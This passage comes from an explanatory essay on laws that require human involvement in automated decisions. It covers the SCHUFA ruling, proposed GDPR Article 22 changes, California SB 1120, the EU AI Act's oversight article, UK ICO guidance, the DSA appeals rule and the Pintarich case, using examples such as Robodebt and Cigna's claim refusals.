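Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how closely people follow it. It was not obvious that a score is a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Allegheny child-welfare tool probably would not count as making the decision by this standard, since screeners investigated only 66% of the cases with a mandatory flag. Cigna's list probably would, if former employees are right that doctors signed its refusals in batches. The CJEU case involved two separate companies, but the same reasoning seems to apply to software and staff within one company.

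Article 22 would not have banned Robodebt or Michigan's fraud findings outright, because a law can authorise automated decisions. The CJEU held that such a law must include safeguards, including a right to human intervention, appropriate mathematical or statistical methods, and measures to correct inaccuracies. The duty to use sound methods would have been more useful against Robodebt than a right to a reviewer, since the manual version of the scheme relied on the same employer totals. But Australian law already required the department to use fortnightly earnings, and the department ignored that requirement for years. In Michigan, the final review covered penalties that people had not appealed, so a right to request human intervention would probably have helped few of those people.

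### The EU's proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to face them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online lender with enough staff to read applications could then more easily justify letting software alone refuse them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

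Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected the change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop it. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing. The GDPR amendments listed in the Council's June 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, include none to Article 22.

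The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions its civil liberties committee proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

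### Clinicians who must decide insurance refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to help review claims, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have since passed laws with similar aims.

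SB 1120 covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so Cigna could not avoid it by pointing out that its system only compares codes with a list. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna says it does its reviews.

Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals when Cigna's doctors were reportedly spending 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 also specifies what the clinician must consider, but sets no minimum time. A doctor who never opened the file could not have considered Nick van Terheyden's medical history, so a refusal like his would be unlawful under these rules. But someone would have to discover that the doctor never opened it. A regulator could check by comparing the time of each signature with a log of the records the doctor opened, if the insurer keeps one.

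Proper reviews would also have cost Cigna much of what it saved by refusing cheap tests, so it might well have kept paying those claims automatically. SB 1120 allows this and adds the cost of human review only to refusals.

Many American employers, however, pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them. Federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules, so even in California many patients don't have this protection.

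### Someone who can step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The systems the Act classifies as high-risk include those that decide who gets public benefits or triage emergency patients. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

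Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. If a system decides 5,000 benefit claims a day, one trained official with the power to stop it might be enough, even if the official doesn't open most of the claims. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

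These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The EU adopted the change on June 29, 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

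Even in full force, Article 14 would not have applied to several of the failures described earlier. It wouldn't cover Discord's bans, because the high-risk list doesn't include ordinary content moderation. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt followed such a rule when it divided a year's income by 26, so it probably would not have counted as AI, although it harmed far more people than most systems that meet the definition.

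For the systems it does cover, Article 14 rests on the assumption Ben Green criticised, that people can notice and correct the software's errors. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is sensible, but awareness won't help an overseer who has only seconds to decide each case.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Most organisations can now let software make significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

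These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says meaningful involvement requires a reviewer who considers the relevant data, understands the system's limits, and has the authority to change the result. The reviewer must check every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks don't qualify. Neither does building the system or entering the data.

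Under this test, if an auditor reads one ban in a thousand afterwards, all the bans are still automated, including the one the auditor reads. Discord's reviews also came too late to count. If a ban was significant enough for the rules to apply, Discord's UK users could have asked for human intervention, but the bug would still have kept them banned.

HMRC told auditors that employees decided every suspension of Child Benefit. It made most of those suspensions in 2025, before the new rules, but they are a useful test of the ICO's criteria. HMRC had dropped the payroll check, so an employee who acted on a travel match alone might not have considered the relevant data. Classifying the suspensions as automated would have changed little under the 2026 rules, because HMRC could still have stopped payments first and provided human review on request, leaving claimants without that month's money while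 they objected.

The draft could matter more in medicine. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that triages patients using urgency categories assigned by software, which is automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients without a second read would probably be covered too. Because this decision uses health data, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. It would also have to let patients ask for a person to intervene, which would partly meet the concerns of the lay members on NICE's committee.

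Under an exception in the ICO's draft guidance, software doesn't count as making a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's system that rejects types of payment card the shop doesn't accept. A department running something like Robodebt could argue that it, too, was only applying a formula. That argument should fail, because the ICO also says that automated decisions need not involve complex algorithms, and it includes penalties and tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects. But the final guidance should make this clearer, since a simple rule can be badly wrong.

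The ICO took comments on the draft until May 29, 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would fail both the ICO's test and that of EU regulators. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 warn organisations that they can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role, and say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

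### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to use software to remove posts and suspend accounts without human review. The platform has to give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff have to supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. The smallest platforms are mostly exempt from the rules on complaints.

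Article 20(6) would have applied to Meta's handling of the video from Al-Shifa Hospital if the user had been in the EU. The Act permits the automated removal but forbids the automated rejection of the appeal. The same would be true of Camille Hanson's appeal over her teaching accounts if software alone refused it.

Article 20(6) would have done little about the Colombian police cartoon, because it only concerns how a platform decides each complaint. It doesn't require the platform to search for other posts taken down for the same reason, so it wouldn't have removed the cartoon from Meta's matching bank.

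A platform could also satisfy the wording with very brief reviews. Reviewing the appeals in the European Commission's figures would take about 90 people at ten seconds per appeal, compared with 2,700 at five minutes. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend, so regulators and courts will have to decide when a person's involvement is too slight to count.

### Disclosure and voluntary standards

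Telling people that software made a decision can help them argue against the decision, though it doesn't give them a reviewer. If van Terheyden had known that a list had flagged the claim and that nobody had read the file, the appeal could have focused on that. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which are useful to researchers.

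The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for content moderation, go further than disclosure. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, quotes the principle that companies should use automation to remove content or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy, whether or not people also review the results. Under this standard, a company can't excuse poor software by adding a reviewer. Green found that many laws have the weakness of allowing this.

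The principle leaves each company to decide how much confidence is enough. YouTube knowingly accepted more mistakes in the spring of 2020 and could have argued that its confidence was still high enough for a pandemic. Compliance would be easier to test if companies published a minimum precision for each penalty, such as 99% for a permanent ban, and stopped automatic bans when an audit found a lower figure. EFF recommends that human moderators decide all appeals and that automation help moderators, not replace them. It also advises lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

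### Whether an unread letter is a decision

All these rules assume that someone or something has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia accepted the tax office's argument that it had not made the decision its letter seemed to announce.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including $335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the officer never read. The letter contained an offer to accept about $839,000 by the end of January 2015, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had sent the letter by mistake and that Pintarich still owed most of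 the interest.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled for the tax office, holding that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, so nobody had decided to cancel it, despite the letter's wording.

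Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision could not depend on human thought because agencies already used software to make decisions in bulk. Kerr said a court should instead look at the agency's normal practice and ask whether the world at large would understand its action as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed a faulty copy without reading it, the tax office would have been bound, and Kerr saw no difference when a computer produced the text. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this.

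Kerr's view gives better protection to people who deal with an automated agency, because they can see the letter but not what an official was thinking. It would sometimes hold an agency to a mistake, but the agency can check its templates more easily than the recipient can. The majority had precedent on its side, and *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

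If the majority's test in *Pintarich* applied to a fully automated system, an agency might disown a favourable result by showing that no official had thought about it. Someone who received an unfavourable result might be able to use the same argument, or might find that there was no decision to challenge. Parliament can prevent this by legislating that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as does an Australian law on business names that Kerr cites. Social security law already let the department use computer programs to make decisions, so the ruling probably would not have cancelled the Robodebt debts.
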